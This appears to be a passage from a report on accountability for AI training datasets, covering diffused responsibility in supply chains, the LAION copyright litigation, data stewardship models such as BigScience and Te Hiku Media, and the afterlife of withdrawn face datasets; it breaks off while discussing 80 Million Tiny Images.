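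Funders cannot fairly be blamed for particular pictures in a dataset, but they can be blamed for the conditions under which people cut corners. One curator told Zhao and colleagues that no academic or industrial organisation wants to spend millions of dollars a year maintaining a dataset. If a funder pays only for collection, probably nobody will read emails about the dataset afterwards. Hutchinson and colleagues conclude that a team should not create a dataset if it can neither pay to maintain it nor accept the risk of leaving it unmaintained.

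For the woman, these arguments are mostly compatible. The student can owe her an explanation, the platform can owe her removal, and the university can owe her a working contact address. The arguments conflict in the man's case. A defender of the student would say that someone who gives data away for research, and promises nothing about commercial products, owes nothing to the customers of a company that uses it. A critic would say that the student published age labels without checking them and should have expected others to rely on them. They disagree about whether giving something away removes the duty to be careful. It may well reduce the student's duty to the company, which could accept the data as it was or leave it, but the man had no such choice.

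### Many hands

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a computer system that it becomes hard to find anyone who answers for the result. Hutchinson and colleagues apply the idea to datasets, where teams often have no clear structure, material may come from third parties, and annotators may be unknown. They also adapt her observation that people use computers as scapegoats. Developers can blame "biased data" for a model's failures as though nobody had selected the data.

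Responsibility for a dataset's ethics can be hard to assign for two reasons. Sometimes one person made the decisive mistake, but nobody kept the records that would identify them. At other times the records are complete and show that everyone contributed a little. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) connects poor record-keeping in AI supply chains with a "nobody's fault" environment, in which it is also hard to find out who could repair the damage. *No One to Blame* (2026) emphasises how responsibility becomes diluted when several roles, teams or levels of an organisation share it. Better records would help identify who made a mistake, but when responsibility is diluted, someone has to decide in advance who will answer for the dataset.

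Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI practitioners in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa, including employees of eight companies, four university researchers and seven contributors to open-source projects. Participants agreed that AI systems could do harm, but usually thought preventing it was the job of someone earlier or later in the supply chain.

Participants whose work was furthest from a finished product saw it as too general to be connected with any particular harm. A researcher who had developed a way to optimise machine-learning models could think of no worrying use beyond the ways people can abuse machine learning in general. Another participant imagined making a machine that makes pipes, and a customer using the pipes for gun barrels.

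One engineer in Widder and Nafus's study worked in the middle of the chain, building demonstrations and benchmarks for machine translation from existing parts. The engineer did not take full responsibility for the open-source framework, expected the next engineer to know about bias, and placed final responsibility with the client who put the service into use. Widder and Nafus noticed that participants often used the passive voice to describe choices they could have made differently. This engineer, for example, said the data "was taken from official available sources".

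The technical lead of a company making virtual-reality services for defence clients was glad to have programme managers as a "buffer" between engineers and users. The lead worried about the company's reputation, but also thought engineers should not have to talk to customers.

Widder and Nafus attribute much of this to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts that people can use without knowing how they work inside. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but it encourages people to treat ignorance of the other parts as good engineering. People can easily treat a downloaded dataset as one of these parts. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the study gives "is this dataset biased?" as an example of a question about earlier work that practitioners can disown, and compares this to Nike's early denials of responsibility for its subcontractors' sweatshops.

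Employers made it easier to pass on responsibility. One participant had no time allotted for ethics and had never been told to worry about it. Others received questionnaires about storage, products or business decisions that they did not feel entitled to answer. Several teams gave the paperwork to contractors. Fast growth was another reason, since a company with 10,000 clients cannot know each of them as well as it knew its first few.

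Some participants nevertheless did more than their job descriptions required. One engineer watched the training videos for a project the client called "object tracking". The videos showed garment workers on shifts from six in the morning to nine at night, and the system would have recorded their breaks as inactivity. The team kept giving the project low priority until the client withdrew. Another team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn face detection into face recognition. These cases suggest that people who say they have no control sometimes have a little, especially when they look at the data.

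The study is good evidence of how practitioners explain their position, but it cannot show how common each attitude is, because the sample was small and came partly through existing contacts. Most participants built software, and people who spend years on one dataset may feel more attached to their work than these participants did. Later work still relies on the study, including *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which cites it on how modularity spreads responsibility.

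Widder and Nafus suggest three ways forward. Companies could keep the division of labour but let each user add to a model's or dataset's documentation as it passes along the supply chain. Customers could go further and ask suppliers whether people consented to the use of their data and whether the annotators earned a fair wage, then write the answers into contracts. Most radically, developers could stop making general-purpose parts and build for particular people. One team did this with community health workers in North Carolina, meeting weekly for 19 months and fortnightly for another six to create a digital intake form for patients.

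The second proposal depends on suppliers wanting to keep their customers. It would work for a seller of labelled photographs, but the student in the portrait example receives nothing from the company and has little reason to answer its questions.

### An owner and a document for every stage

Hutchinson and colleagues, who all worked at Google, propose deciding who is responsible before anything goes wrong. They borrow five stages from software engineering, and each stage would have its own document and people assigned to it.

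| Stage | Document | Questions it answers | Main roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Requirements specification | Who needs the data, and for what? Do the uses limit how the team may collect it? | Requirements owner, stakeholders, reviewer |
| Design | Design document | Would an existing dataset do? What is the team assuming or giving up? | Design owner, subject expert, reviewer |
| Implementation | Diary | How did the team carry out the design, and why that way? What did it not expect? | Data creators and labellers |
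| Testing | Testing report | Does the dataset meet its requirements? Is it safe to use? | Data scientist, adversarial tester |
| Maintenance | Maintenance plan | How will someone find and fix errors and outdated data? | Maintainer, funder, people who report errors or contest data |

The requirements document also records who makes decisions about each intended or unintended use and whom it will affect. The diary focuses on reasons, because computer files often show what a team did but rarely why. Hutchinson and colleagues recommend treating a dataset as "guilty until proven innocent", so an adversarial tester looks for possible sources of harm, such as private details, stereotypes or openings for malicious use.

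With these documents, the student would have had to state whether the age labels were meant for commercial products. A tester could have compared a few hundred guesses with known ages and found the error before release. The woman would have had a recognised role in contesting the data and a maintainer to write to.

The scheme suits a company with enough staff to separate the roles, but a lone student would own every stage. Even in a company, being named as an owner in a document does not give someone the power to stop a release. *Law at the Speed of AI* similarly argues that recording a company as the owner of an AI system in a register does not in itself make it responsible for layers it cannot control. Hutchinson and colleagues deliberately focus on providing information, which they call necessary but not sufficient for accountability. Who will question the owners and impose consequences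 has to be decided separately.

Dividing the work into stages is also in some tension with what Widder and Nafus found, because it may encourage each owner to think only about their own stage. If the design owner assumes that the tester will check the ages, and the tester checks only what the requirements mention, nobody will catch the error, even if all five documents are well kept. One remedy is to give a single person responsibility for the whole dataset and the authority to delay its release. Hutchinson and colleagues partly guard against the problem by having reviewers examine the requirements and the design, and by letting teams return to earlier stages.

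### When authors declare that they bear all responsibility

In its early years, the NeurIPS datasets track required authors to submit a short statement that they bore all responsibility for any violation of rights, and to confirm the data's licence. The statement shows complainants who is responsible, and it may lead authors to check their sources before they sign. If the statement proves false, the conference has a clear reason to demand changes or withdraw the paper.

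The statement can do little more than that. The woman in the portrait example did not sign anything, so she keeps any claims she has against the platform or the company. A court would decide who is liable from the law and the facts, and a statement made to a conference probably would not transfer another party's liability to the student. The statement also does not provide money for compensation or someone to read complaints five years later. It covers violations of rights, but wrong age labels may harm the man without violating any right in the photographs.

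The word "all" is also hard to justify. If reviewers notice that a dataset contains children's medical records and accept the paper anyway, they share responsibility for that decision, even if the authors signed the statement. A more useful statement would specify which rights the authors checked, what they could not establish, and which institution will handle complaints if they leave.

### The charge of data laundering

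Responsibility can also get lost between a research organisation and a company. Critics call this "data laundering", by analogy with money that passes through a respectable business to hide where it came from. The charge runs as follows:

1. The law gives nonprofit organisations and universities more freedom to copy material for research than it gives companies.
2. A nonprofit uses that freedom to build a dataset and releases it to everyone.
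3. A company, which may have helped to pay for the dataset, trains a commercial product on it.
4. When someone objects, the company refers them to the organisation that collected the data, and the organisation says that it only did research.

The main example is LAION, a German nonprofit association founded in July 2021. It created LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion image addresses with captions. Researchers later found that some of the addresses led to illegal images. Stability AI, a commercial company, helped to fund the dataset and trained its image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it. German courts considered part of the question of what these industry links imply about LAION's responsibility when Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer from Berlin, sued the association.

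CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) gives the facts in an English version of the court's press release. LAION began with an American dataset of image addresses and descriptions. In the second half of 2021 it downloaded the images and used software to check whether each one matched its description. It discarded poor matches and put the addresses and descriptions of the rest into its own dataset, without the images. One of the images was a preview of a photograph by Kneschke on a picture agency's website. The agency's terms prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". According to heise online's *Laion versus stock photographer*, LAION said it had deleted the image after analysing it.

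Kneschke asked the court to stop LAION from copying the photograph for such datasets. LAION relied on exceptions in copyright law. The two most relevant cover text and data mining, which means analysing works automatically to obtain information. Section 44b of the German Copyright Act lets anyone, including a company, copy lawfully accessible works for this purpose unless the rights holder has opted out. For works online, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Section 60d lets research organisations with non-commercial aims copy works for scientific text and data mining, and rights holders cannot opt out.

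The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024 because of the research exception. Pesch (2025), in *The case of LAION*, calls this the first public German decision on text and data mining in machine learning. The two sides had disagreed about LAION's actual purpose (LG Hamburg, *Urteil vom 27.09.2024*, 2024). The court left open whether the general exception in section 44b also applied.

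On 10 December 2025 the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal, relying on both exceptions. The court held that checking whether a picture matches its caption was already data mining, so it did not matter whether later AI training would also count. The agency's ban applied to Kneschke's picture, but he had not shown that software at the time of the download could read a ban written in ordinary language. Even if he had, the research exception would still have covered LAION.

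The appeal court also addressed the central part of the laundering charge. It treated creating the dataset as applied research because LAION had worked methodically towards future knowledge in a way that others could check. Commercial companies could use the dataset, but the court considered this a natural consequence of making it available to everyone. According to the court's press release, Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), no private company had a determining influence on LAION. Such influence could have disqualified LAION from the research exception.

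Kneschke took the case to the Federal Court of Justice, which heard it on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction, so the remaining question was whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that data mining means evaluating large amounts of data, whereas LAION had compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining. UNTERNEHMEN-HEUTE's *Datensatz für KI-Training* reported these arguments and Koch's remark that the court must refer open questions about the underlying European directive to the EU's Court of Justice. A few days later, Preiss's *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026) described the German court as about to make such a referral. The German court is due to announce its decision on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos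 für KI-Training* (2026).

LAION's defence is strong on the narrow legal question. It released the dataset for free, without the images, and gave universities and small laboratories a resource that large companies could build for themselves. Excluding commercial users would have made the release less open and might not have stopped them. Research organisations may also have less of a legal advantage over companies than critics assume. In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, concluded in a case against Google that the general mining exception usually covers AI training, provided the developer has lawful access to the works. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) notes that the court often follows such opinions but is not bound by them. If the court agrees, a nonprofit's research status would give a company a legal advantage mainly for works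 whose owners have opted out.

Even for those works, the research exception does not pass to the company along with the dataset. LAION-5B contains only web addresses for its pictures, so a company that wants the pictures must download them again, and each download is a new copy that needs its own legal justification. The Hamburg courts ruled on copying that LAION did in 2021. They did not decide whether Stability AI or anyone else could lawfully train a model, so their rulings do not give companies permission to do so.

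The charge is more persuasive as a complaint about accountability. LAION did the searching and filtering that made the pictures useful to companies. Yet the nonprofit may tell someone who objects that other websites host the pictures, and a company may tell them that it did not compile the list. The student behind the portrait dataset would be in a weaker position than LAION, having published the photographs and not just links to them. A court that accepted a brief download for analysis might not accept publication. And copyright protects the photographers, so even if every one of them lost in court, that would not settle who answers to the woman in the picture.

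## Data stewards: who looks after a dataset once it exists

A data steward is a person or body with a continuing duty to look after a dataset and decide on its use. The woman who found her portrait in the student's dataset needs somebody who can remove it, and another person may need the same ten years from now. The dataset has no steward, because the student has moved to another job and the platform only stores the files.

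### Four meanings of stewardship

In *Data Stewardship Decoded*, Verhulst (2025) distinguishes four meanings of "data stewardship": a set of skills, a job, an intermediary organisation and a set of principles.

A data steward's skills include auditing data, weighing the ethics of its use, vetting partners, winning over colleagues and explaining results to outsiders. Verhulst co-founded the GovLab and The Data Tank, which train people in these skills.

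A data steward's job resembles a chief data officer's, but it involves dealing with people outside the organisation. In a hospital, the chief data officer would make sure that patients' scans are stored securely and lawfully, while the steward would negotiate with a university that wants to train a model on them and, if the hospital agreed, try to protect the patients from harm.

An intermediary organisation does similar work for several parties. It negotiates with those who hold data and those who want it over who gets access and for what purpose. It can be a data trust, in which trustees manage data for others, or a data cooperative, which its members control.

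The principles are mostly the established FAIR ones, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Verhulst adds that data should be ready for AI, meaning labelled and structured for training and checked for bias. A dataset could satisfy most of these principles with nobody in charge of it. The woman with the portrait needs someone to write to, so only the job and the organisation are of much use to her.

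### Creators, hosts, owners and controllers

Several other parties have a claim to a dataset or a duty towards it, but a dataset can have all of them and still lack a steward, as the portrait example shows.

| Role | What gives someone the role | Who has it in the portrait example |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | Assembling and releasing the dataset | The student |
| Curator | Choosing, labelling and organising the contents | The student, until graduation |
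| Host | Storing the files and letting others download them | The public platform |
| Legal owner | Copyright or another right in the material | Mostly the photographers |
| Data controller | Deciding why and how to process personal data | The student or the university, and the company for its own copy |
| Steward | A continuing duty to look after the dataset and decide on its use | Nobody |

A photographer can object to the copying of their own pictures but has no say over the other photographs in a dataset. The GDPR's "controller" comes closest to a steward, because people can ask it to delete their data, but its duties cover only personal data. Privacy law does not oblige it to accept better labels from another laboratory or to judge whether a proposed study is worthwhile.

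### Does a dataset need a steward?

The argument for stewards is that someone must make decisions about a dataset for as long as people use it, and its creators will not be there to do so. Stewards therefore need the authority to make those decisions and the funding to continue the work. Peng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after studying retracted datasets. Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer a way to test this argument in one field in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*.

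A search for papers that introduced new recordings of real driving found about 640 from 2012 to 2026, covering nearly 50 countries. The researchers started with more than 26,000 papers that cited five well-known driving datasets, used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts, and then checked the results by hand. A few of the datasets received most of the citations, while hundreds were cited rarely or never.

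Questions about a dataset can arise years after its release. Yoo and colleagues tested recent models on Seeing Through Fog, a collection of driving scenes from northern Europe published in 2020. When asked to name the weather in 200 frames labelled clear, one model answered "snow" for 53, and in 47 of those it also described the road as covered in snow. The model may have counted snow on the ground, while the annotators counted only falling snow. Someone who knows the labelling rules could settle this in an email and add a note for the next user.

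A dataset that nobody uses needs few such decisions. Much of the driving collection probably goes unused, although citations are only a rough measure of use. The people recorded in an unused dataset may still want to be removed from it, so the need for a steward depends on a dataset's contents as well as its popularity.

The claim that creators move on is plausible but less well supported. Yoo and colleagues describe broken download links, expired hosting, outdated documentation and programs that no longer run. They attribute the decay to a system that leaves upkeep to the creators, even though students graduate, researchers change subject and grants end. But their paper is a position paper, and they did not count the broken links or trace what happened to the creators. They also acknowledge that researchers may neglect some datasets because they prefer more reliable ones. Some projects also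 outlast their founders' studies, such as the UCI repository, which dates from 1987.

Users could also maintain datasets after the creators leave, without a separate steward for each one. Yoo and colleagues propose a shared platform where users would report errors, correct labels and repair software. One group could contribute recordings and another could label them. Volunteers already manage a very large collection this way on the Wikimedia projects, which include Wikipedia. Jernite and colleagues, who used these projects as a model for their own plan, note that the editors write the policies and build many of the tools themselves.

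Sharing the upkeep of a dataset reduces the work, but someone still needs the authority to make decisions, such as when a pedestrian asks for a recording to be deleted and the laboratory that made it objects. Yoo and colleagues leave open who would run their platform and settle disputes. They think that control by a single institution would create conflicts of interest, while full decentralisation would be hard to sustain. They point to iNaturalist, a website for recording wildlife, which has a steering committee drawn from several groups. They also warn that a platform could shut down suddenly if it lost its funding, and they do not identify a funder.

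A creator with no one to take over a dataset could instead set a date for withdrawing it. This would at least prevent a collection of portraits from staying online indefinitely by default.

### BigScience's plan

The most detailed design for stewarding AI training data comes from BigScience, a one-year research collaboration of more than a thousand people that began in May 2021 and trained the multilingual language model BLOOM. Jernite and colleagues, who worked on its data governance, proposed dividing responsibility among six kinds of actor.

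*Rights-holders* are the people and organisations with privacy or property rights in the data. *Providers*, such as newspapers and archives, supply it. *Hosts* store it and control access. *Modelers* are the researchers who want to use it. A *stewardship organisation* gives all of them a place to negotiate, and *helpers*, including lawyers and advocacy groups, advise it. BigScience's hosts would also make many of the decisions that this report assigns to a steward.

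Suppose a newspaper in Dakar has an archive of articles in Wolof. It signs a contract with a host, perhaps a university library in Senegal. The contract sets out who may use the articles and for what purposes. The library can decline all or part of the archive. It prepares its own copy of whatever it accepts and tries to remove personal information from that copy.

A research group then asks the library for access. The group must accept the newspaper's conditions and any the library adds, and must agree not to pass the articles on. If a man named in an article asks for his details to be removed, the library decides whether the request is legitimate and, if it is, deletes them. The library can also require the researchers to replace their copy after a fixed period, so that the deleted text does not remain on their computers.

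Jernite, Pai and colleagues (2022) say in *Social Context of LLMs*, an essay on the project, that the host should be close to the provider. A library in Senegal would have a better idea than one in California of what the newspaper meant to allow. A host and provider in the same country are also more likely to understand their legal rights in the same way.

The stewardship organisation would not sign any of these contracts. It would write templates for providers that cannot afford a lawyer, and classify licences so that a host could combine data from several sources without breaking anyone's conditions. Authority over the data would pass down from the rights-holders through the contracts.

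Money is the weakest part of the plan. Under Jernite and colleagues' draft contract, providers receive no royalties and each side pays its own costs. The library in Dakar would therefore have to pay for storage, security and staff, perhaps for decades. A provider might get a cleaned version of its data in return, which is a modest benefit given that the project lists a share in the financial and social rewards among its values.

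The draft also shows how hard it is to make a permission both dependable and reversible. It calls the provider's licence "irrevocable" and "perpetual", yet lets either side end the contract after giving reasons, 60 days' notice and a chance to renegotiate. Both must then stop using the data within 14 days and delete it. Anything already made with the data is unaffected, so the newspaper could withdraw its articles from the library but not from a finished model.

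### How much of it BigScience carried out

BigScience did not manage to set up the full international organisation. The *BLOOM* paper (2022) explains that there was too little time between the start of the project and the start of training. The project's web page, *Data Governance*, describes an attempt to find out whether a small network of custodians was feasible. In June 2022, the essay by Jernite and colleagues still described the organisation as under construction.

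BigScience applied parts of the plan to ROOTS, the 1.6-terabyte text collection it used to train BLOOM. The team asked some providers for explicit permission, including the French newspaper *Le Monde* and the Allen Institute for AI, which manages a large collection of scientific papers. The team kept the sources separate until late in processing so it could follow each one's conditions. After considering licences, privacy risks and its agreements with the original custodians, it judged that it could distribute 223 of the 498 component datasets. Researchers who needed the rest could apply with a description of their project.

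BigScience itself did much of what the local hosts were supposed to do. It had authority from the providers that had agreed, but 38 per cent of the text came from a general web crawl. Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023) concede in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* that identifying the writers of crawled text and asking for their consent was next to impossible. They removed items such as email addresses and phone numbers from the crawled text, but say the removal was far from exhaustive. BigScience's founding grant was for time on a French public supercomputer and did not pay for staff to look after the data.

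BigScience was a one-year project and never had the chance to try most of the plan, so it would be unfair to call the plan a failure. The project showed that a team can keep track of nearly 500 sources and release them on different terms. No one has yet tested whether independent institutions would take on the cost of hosting.

### The Bridge2AI datasets

Through its Bridge2AI programme, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for four large biomedical and behavioural datasets, intended to be well documented and ready for AI research. In *Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications*, Clayton, Rose and colleagues (2025) draw lessons from how the four projects governed their data.

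The projects had to decide what data to collect and why, where to keep it, who could see it, how much control participants would have over sharing it, and how to respond to public concerns. Consent depended on how a project had obtained its data. A team that recruits volunteers can explain future uses to them, but a team that reuses old hospital records may never meet the patients.

Each project made its own arrangements for public input and storage, and set its own criteria for access and downloading. A steward might grant access without allowing downloads, so that a researcher could analyse records on the repository's computers but not take a copy. This keeps later corrections and removals effective.

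Clayton and colleagues found enough in common among the four projects to suggest shared good practice, and argue that projects should govern their data at every step, not only at release. Their lessons come from well-funded health research, where committees and access rules are familiar, so a student scraping data from the web could not easily follow them. Even these projects had unresolved questions about long-term storage and future uses. A grant can cover building a dataset and appointing people to govern it, but leave open who will pay them after it ends.

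### Repositories with gated access

In a gated repository, people must meet a condition before they can download the data. In the least restrictive ones, users only have to identify themselves and accept terms. For example, anyone can read the page for BigScience's *roots_en_uncorpus*, one of the English parts of ROOTS, but users must log in, share contact details and agree to the project's ethical charter to download the files.

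Such a gate gives the steward a list of users, which the student behind the portraits never had. The steward can then tell users about a withdrawn photograph or a faulty label, and can point to the terms they accepted if they misuse the data. A determined liar can still get through the gate.

Stricter access controls require an application that someone reads. BigScience opened the full ROOTS collection only to members of its data organisation, which researchers could apply to join. It also built a public search page, described in *The ROOTS Search Tool* (2023), where anyone could examine the sources and give feedback while access to the full text stayed controlled. Writers could use it to look for their own work without having to show that they had a research project.

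Older repositories for language research, such as the Linguistic Data Consortium, fund controlled access through membership fees. Members can get many datasets from one place, and versions stay fixed, so results remain comparable. Jernite and colleagues list the membership cost and delays among the drawbacks, but they object more strongly to the governing organisation having full say over sharing. The people the data describes may have no part in that organisation, and they usually cannot see how it makes its decisions and have no way to challenge them.

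### Community control and Māori speech data

Some communities want to make these decisions themselves. In a 2020 article, Carroll and colleagues set out the CARE principles for Indigenous data governance: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. FAIR aims to make data easy to find and reuse, while CARE addresses who benefits from the reuse and who has the right to refuse it. The two are compatible, since a public catalogue can list recordings without giving everyone access to them.

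CARE does not appoint a steward or provide a budget. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, puts the same idea into practice. It collected recordings of people speaking te reo Māori, the Māori language, and used them to develop speech recognition. Its licence is named after *kaitiakitanga*, a Māori concept of guardianship, and Te Hiku regards itself as the data's guardian, not its owner.

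Outsiders must ask Te Hiku for permission, and it can refuse uses that would not benefit Māori. It could turn away even a wealthy company whose purpose is purely commercial, which an ordinary open licence would not allow. Its authority comes partly from holding the recordings and partly from the trust of the people who made them. New Zealand's government has helped to fund its language technology.

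Jernite and colleagues mention a Māori data licence as a reason to let data providers write their own terms, because standard legal forms may not express a community's values. They also describe a conflict at Wikimedia, whose open licences limit contributors' control over later use. Some Indigenous communities are poorly represented on Wikipedia but worry that others will exploit any knowledge they share there.

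Community control leaves open who should decide when a speaker and the guardian disagree. A speaker might want their recording to be free for everyone when the guardian wants to restrict it, or might object to a use the guardian has approved. Individual consent does not settle this, because a language belongs to more people than the one speaking. A guardian that regularly consults its community has a better claim to decide than one that only says it represents them. A licence can also do little about a company that collects Māori speech elsewhere, for instance from online videos.

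### Vague titles, weak powers and slow access

A word with four meanings is arguably a poor basis for policy. Verhulst lists ambiguity as a risk, along with resistance to change and a lack of resources, and notes that it is hard to argue for spending on something so loosely defined. The proposed remedies are standard definitions, training and a professional association.

An association might help, but it would not resolve a conflict within the job. Verhulst wants stewards to open up data for public benefit and to protect people from its misuse. If an employer judges a steward by the number of new partnerships, the steward has an incentive to approve them. The woman who wants her portrait removed needs a steward who can refuse without being penalized. A job description should therefore state what the steward may refuse, who can overrule them and who pays their salary.

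Many stewards would have little power. A steward appointed today for the portrait dataset could take down the woman's picture and turn away new users, but could not make the company delete its copy. BigScience's stewardship organisation would have had no contract to enforce. BigScience's data hosts would have had much more power, because they would have controlled the files and had a signed agreement with every user. This suggests appointing a steward before release, while there is still only one copy to control.

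Researchers reasonably complain that gatekeeping slows them down. Applications take time, and a committee may favour well-known universities. Yoo and colleagues cite difficult access as one reason researchers neglect so many driving datasets. China has produced more of these datasets than any other country, but its datasets attract comparatively few citations, which Yoo and colleagues think may be partly due to limits on access and licensing.

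In their essay on BigScience, Jernite and colleagues reply that reproducible research does not require open data. If researchers used only data that anyone may copy, they would exclude communities that want to take part without giving up control. Shared statistics and visualisations can answer some questions, and for others a host can grant access for a particular purpose. Some advocates of openness accept part of this. *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Tarkowski, 2025), a white paper written with the Open Source Initiative, recommends releasing more open data but also using other arrangements for data that people cannot share openly. Verhulst helped to design the paper, so its support for stewardship is not independent of his.

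The reply works better for some kinds of research than for others. The search page is enough to find out how often a name appears in ROOTS, but retraining BLOOM requires all the text. If the host has since deleted items at people's request, even a researcher with full access cannot repeat the original training exactly. The host can record what changed between versions, which would at least help explain a different result.

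How strictly a steward should control access to a dataset depends on what it contains. Making researchers wait a month for pictures of handwritten digits would achieve nothing, but the same wait seems reasonable for 200,000 labelled faces. Driving recordings are harder to judge because they may seem to show only roads. Yoo and colleagues point out that the recordings can reveal where people live and how they travel each day, and that contributors may not realise what they are giving away.

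## Correction and withdrawal: what happens when a dataset is found harmful

Suppose the university appoints a steward for the student's portraits, and the steward receives two complaints. A woman wants her picture out of the dataset, and the age labels are wrong for one ethnic group. The steward could correct the dataset, deprecate it or ask the platform to remove it. The company could also try to undo the dataset's effects on the model it has trained. These actions affect different copies and users, though people often call any of them "taking the dataset down".

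### Four ways to act

To correct a dataset, its creators release a new version with the faults repaired or the offending items taken out. As Luccioni, Corry and colleagues recount in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, ImageNet's creators removed more than 600,000 images in 2019 after finding 1,593 of the dataset's 2,832 categories of people potentially offensive. A correction only helps people who switch to the new version. When Björn Barz and Joachim Denzler found that up to 10 per cent of the test images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had duplicates in the training set, they published a repaired version, but other researchers went on using the originals.

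Corrections made elsewhere can also fail to reach a dataset. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) looked at peS2o, a collection of academic papers for training language models. In a sample of 145 retracted papers, 115 (79 per cent) had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the collection.

A dataset may remain available after it is deprecated. *Deprecate datasets*, a guide from Luxembourg's national data service (LNDS), gives the example of employment statistics for 2020. Once newer figures exist, a deprecation notice discourages people from using the old ones in new analyses, but they can still look them up.

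Removing a dataset from its host stops downloads only from that host. If the host gives no reason, a visitor cannot tell a withdrawn dataset from a broken link. *Deprecating a Data Package*, a guide from the environmental data repository EDI, therefore instructs owners to add a deprecation notice to the dataset's record before they delete anything.

Correcting or withdrawing a dataset does not change a model that has already learned from it. A developer can delete the model, retrain it without the data, or try "machine unlearning", a family of methods for removing the influence of particular items. Luccioni and colleagues cite work in which researchers recovered details of removed data even after retraining. Regulators have sometimes required deletion. In 2021 a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Ever, a photo-app company that had misled its customers about face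 recognition, to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with customers' pictures.

### Two withdrawn face datasets and their afterlife

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, studied how researchers use datasets years after their release, including after withdrawal. From a list of 54 datasets of faces and people they chose three:

- Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), released in 2007, contains faces from Yahoo News articles and tests whether a program can tell that two pictures show the same person. It was the most cited dataset on the list.
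- MS-Celeb-1M, released by Microsoft researchers in 2016, has about 10 million images of supposed celebrities, many of whom were fairly ordinary people.
- DukeMTMC, also from 2016, consists of video footage from the campus of Duke University, for testing programs that follow people from one camera to another.

MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC were withdrawn by their creators in April 2019, after the researchers Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace had shown that the people pictured had not consented and that companies tied to mass surveillance were using the data. Neither withdrawal came with a clear instruction to stop using the data. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over". DukeMTMC's website simply disappeared, and one of the dataset's creators apologised in the student newspaper for breaking the ethics board's conditions by filming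 outdoors and releasing the footage without protections.

In December 2020 Peng and colleagues collected papers that cited the three datasets or their better-known derivatives, including models trained on the data. Peng read a sample of 946 papers to see what data each had used. Among the sampled papers from 2020, 73 used DukeMTMC or a derivative and 54 used MS-Celeb-1M or a derivative. The sample covered a fifth of the papers on each of these two datasets, so the full number of uses that year is in the hundreds.

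Most of these uses involved derivative datasets or trained models rather than the original files. For DukeMTMC, 72 of the 73 uses were through derivative datasets, including 63 through DukeMTMC-ReID. Its makers had cropped images of people from the footage, apparently by an automatic process, to test whether programs can recognise the same person in different pictures. MS-Celeb-1M itself accounted for 11 uses, its derivative datasets for 17 and models trained on it for 26. Somebody had also uploaded the full dataset to a file-sharing site less than two months after Microsoft withdrew it.

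Researchers who published in 2020 may have finished their experiments before April 2019 or never heard about the withdrawal, so the publication date does not prove that they ignored it. In other respects the figures are probably too low, because Peng and colleagues did not have a complete list of derivatives and could not see use outside published research. They also found 21 GitHub repositories that offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects using the dataset in December 2022. That may be a real decline, but the 2023 study searched by dataset name and could have missed pages that offered a finished model without naming the dataset.

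Derivatives can also create new problems. Of the 41 that Peng and colleagues examined, 21 made a new application possible, such as recognising people who wear masks, and seven added labels, including gender, race and "attractiveness". Because the pictures have already been collected, an ethically doubtful dataset is easier to make this way than from scratch.

LFW's creators never withdrew it, and its history shows how a dataset can become a problem without changing. Early programs did so badly on LFW that nobody could have sold them, but by the time of the study, companies were advertising the LFW scores of at least four commercial systems. In 2019, twelve years after the release, a disclaimer appeared on the dataset's website warning against using LFW to conclude that a program is fit for commercial purposes.

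Peng and colleagues make recommendations for dataset creators, conferences and users. Creators should say explicitly when they have retracted a dataset, and try to make this visible wherever copies or derivatives remain. They should keep the documentation in a lasting repository, because the MS-Celeb-1M licence, which prohibited redistribution, disappeared along with the dataset's website. They can also require people to ask before making derivatives, except for kinds approved in advance. Conferences should ask authors to check whether their datasets have been retracted, and might review proposals for new datasets before anyone collects them. Users should identify exactly which version of a dataset they used. Peng and colleagues could not always determine the version in papers that used one of the datasets they studied.

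Some creators told the researchers that such duties would make an undervalued job even less attractive, and the researchers concede the tension. The evidence suggests that a little effort would achieve the most if directed at popular derivatives. One request to whoever offered DukeMTMC-ReID could have reached 63 of the 73 recorded uses, many more than any notice on Duke's own page. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) says it is nearly impossible for researchers to control a dataset after releasing it openly. That is true of stray copies on file-sharing sites, but a handful of popular derivatives is easier to manage.

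### Tiny Images

Antonio Torralba and Bill Freeman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Rob Fergus of New York University were much clearer about withdrawing 80 Million Tiny Images, their dataset from 2006. They had taken a long list of nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and used software to download pictures for each noun from search engines. Nobody had screened the list for insults. *Large image datasets* (2020), an audit by Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane, exposed the offensive labels that resulted. VentureBeat reported that nearly 2,000 images were labelled with a racist slur, and that other labels included "rape suspect" and "child molester".

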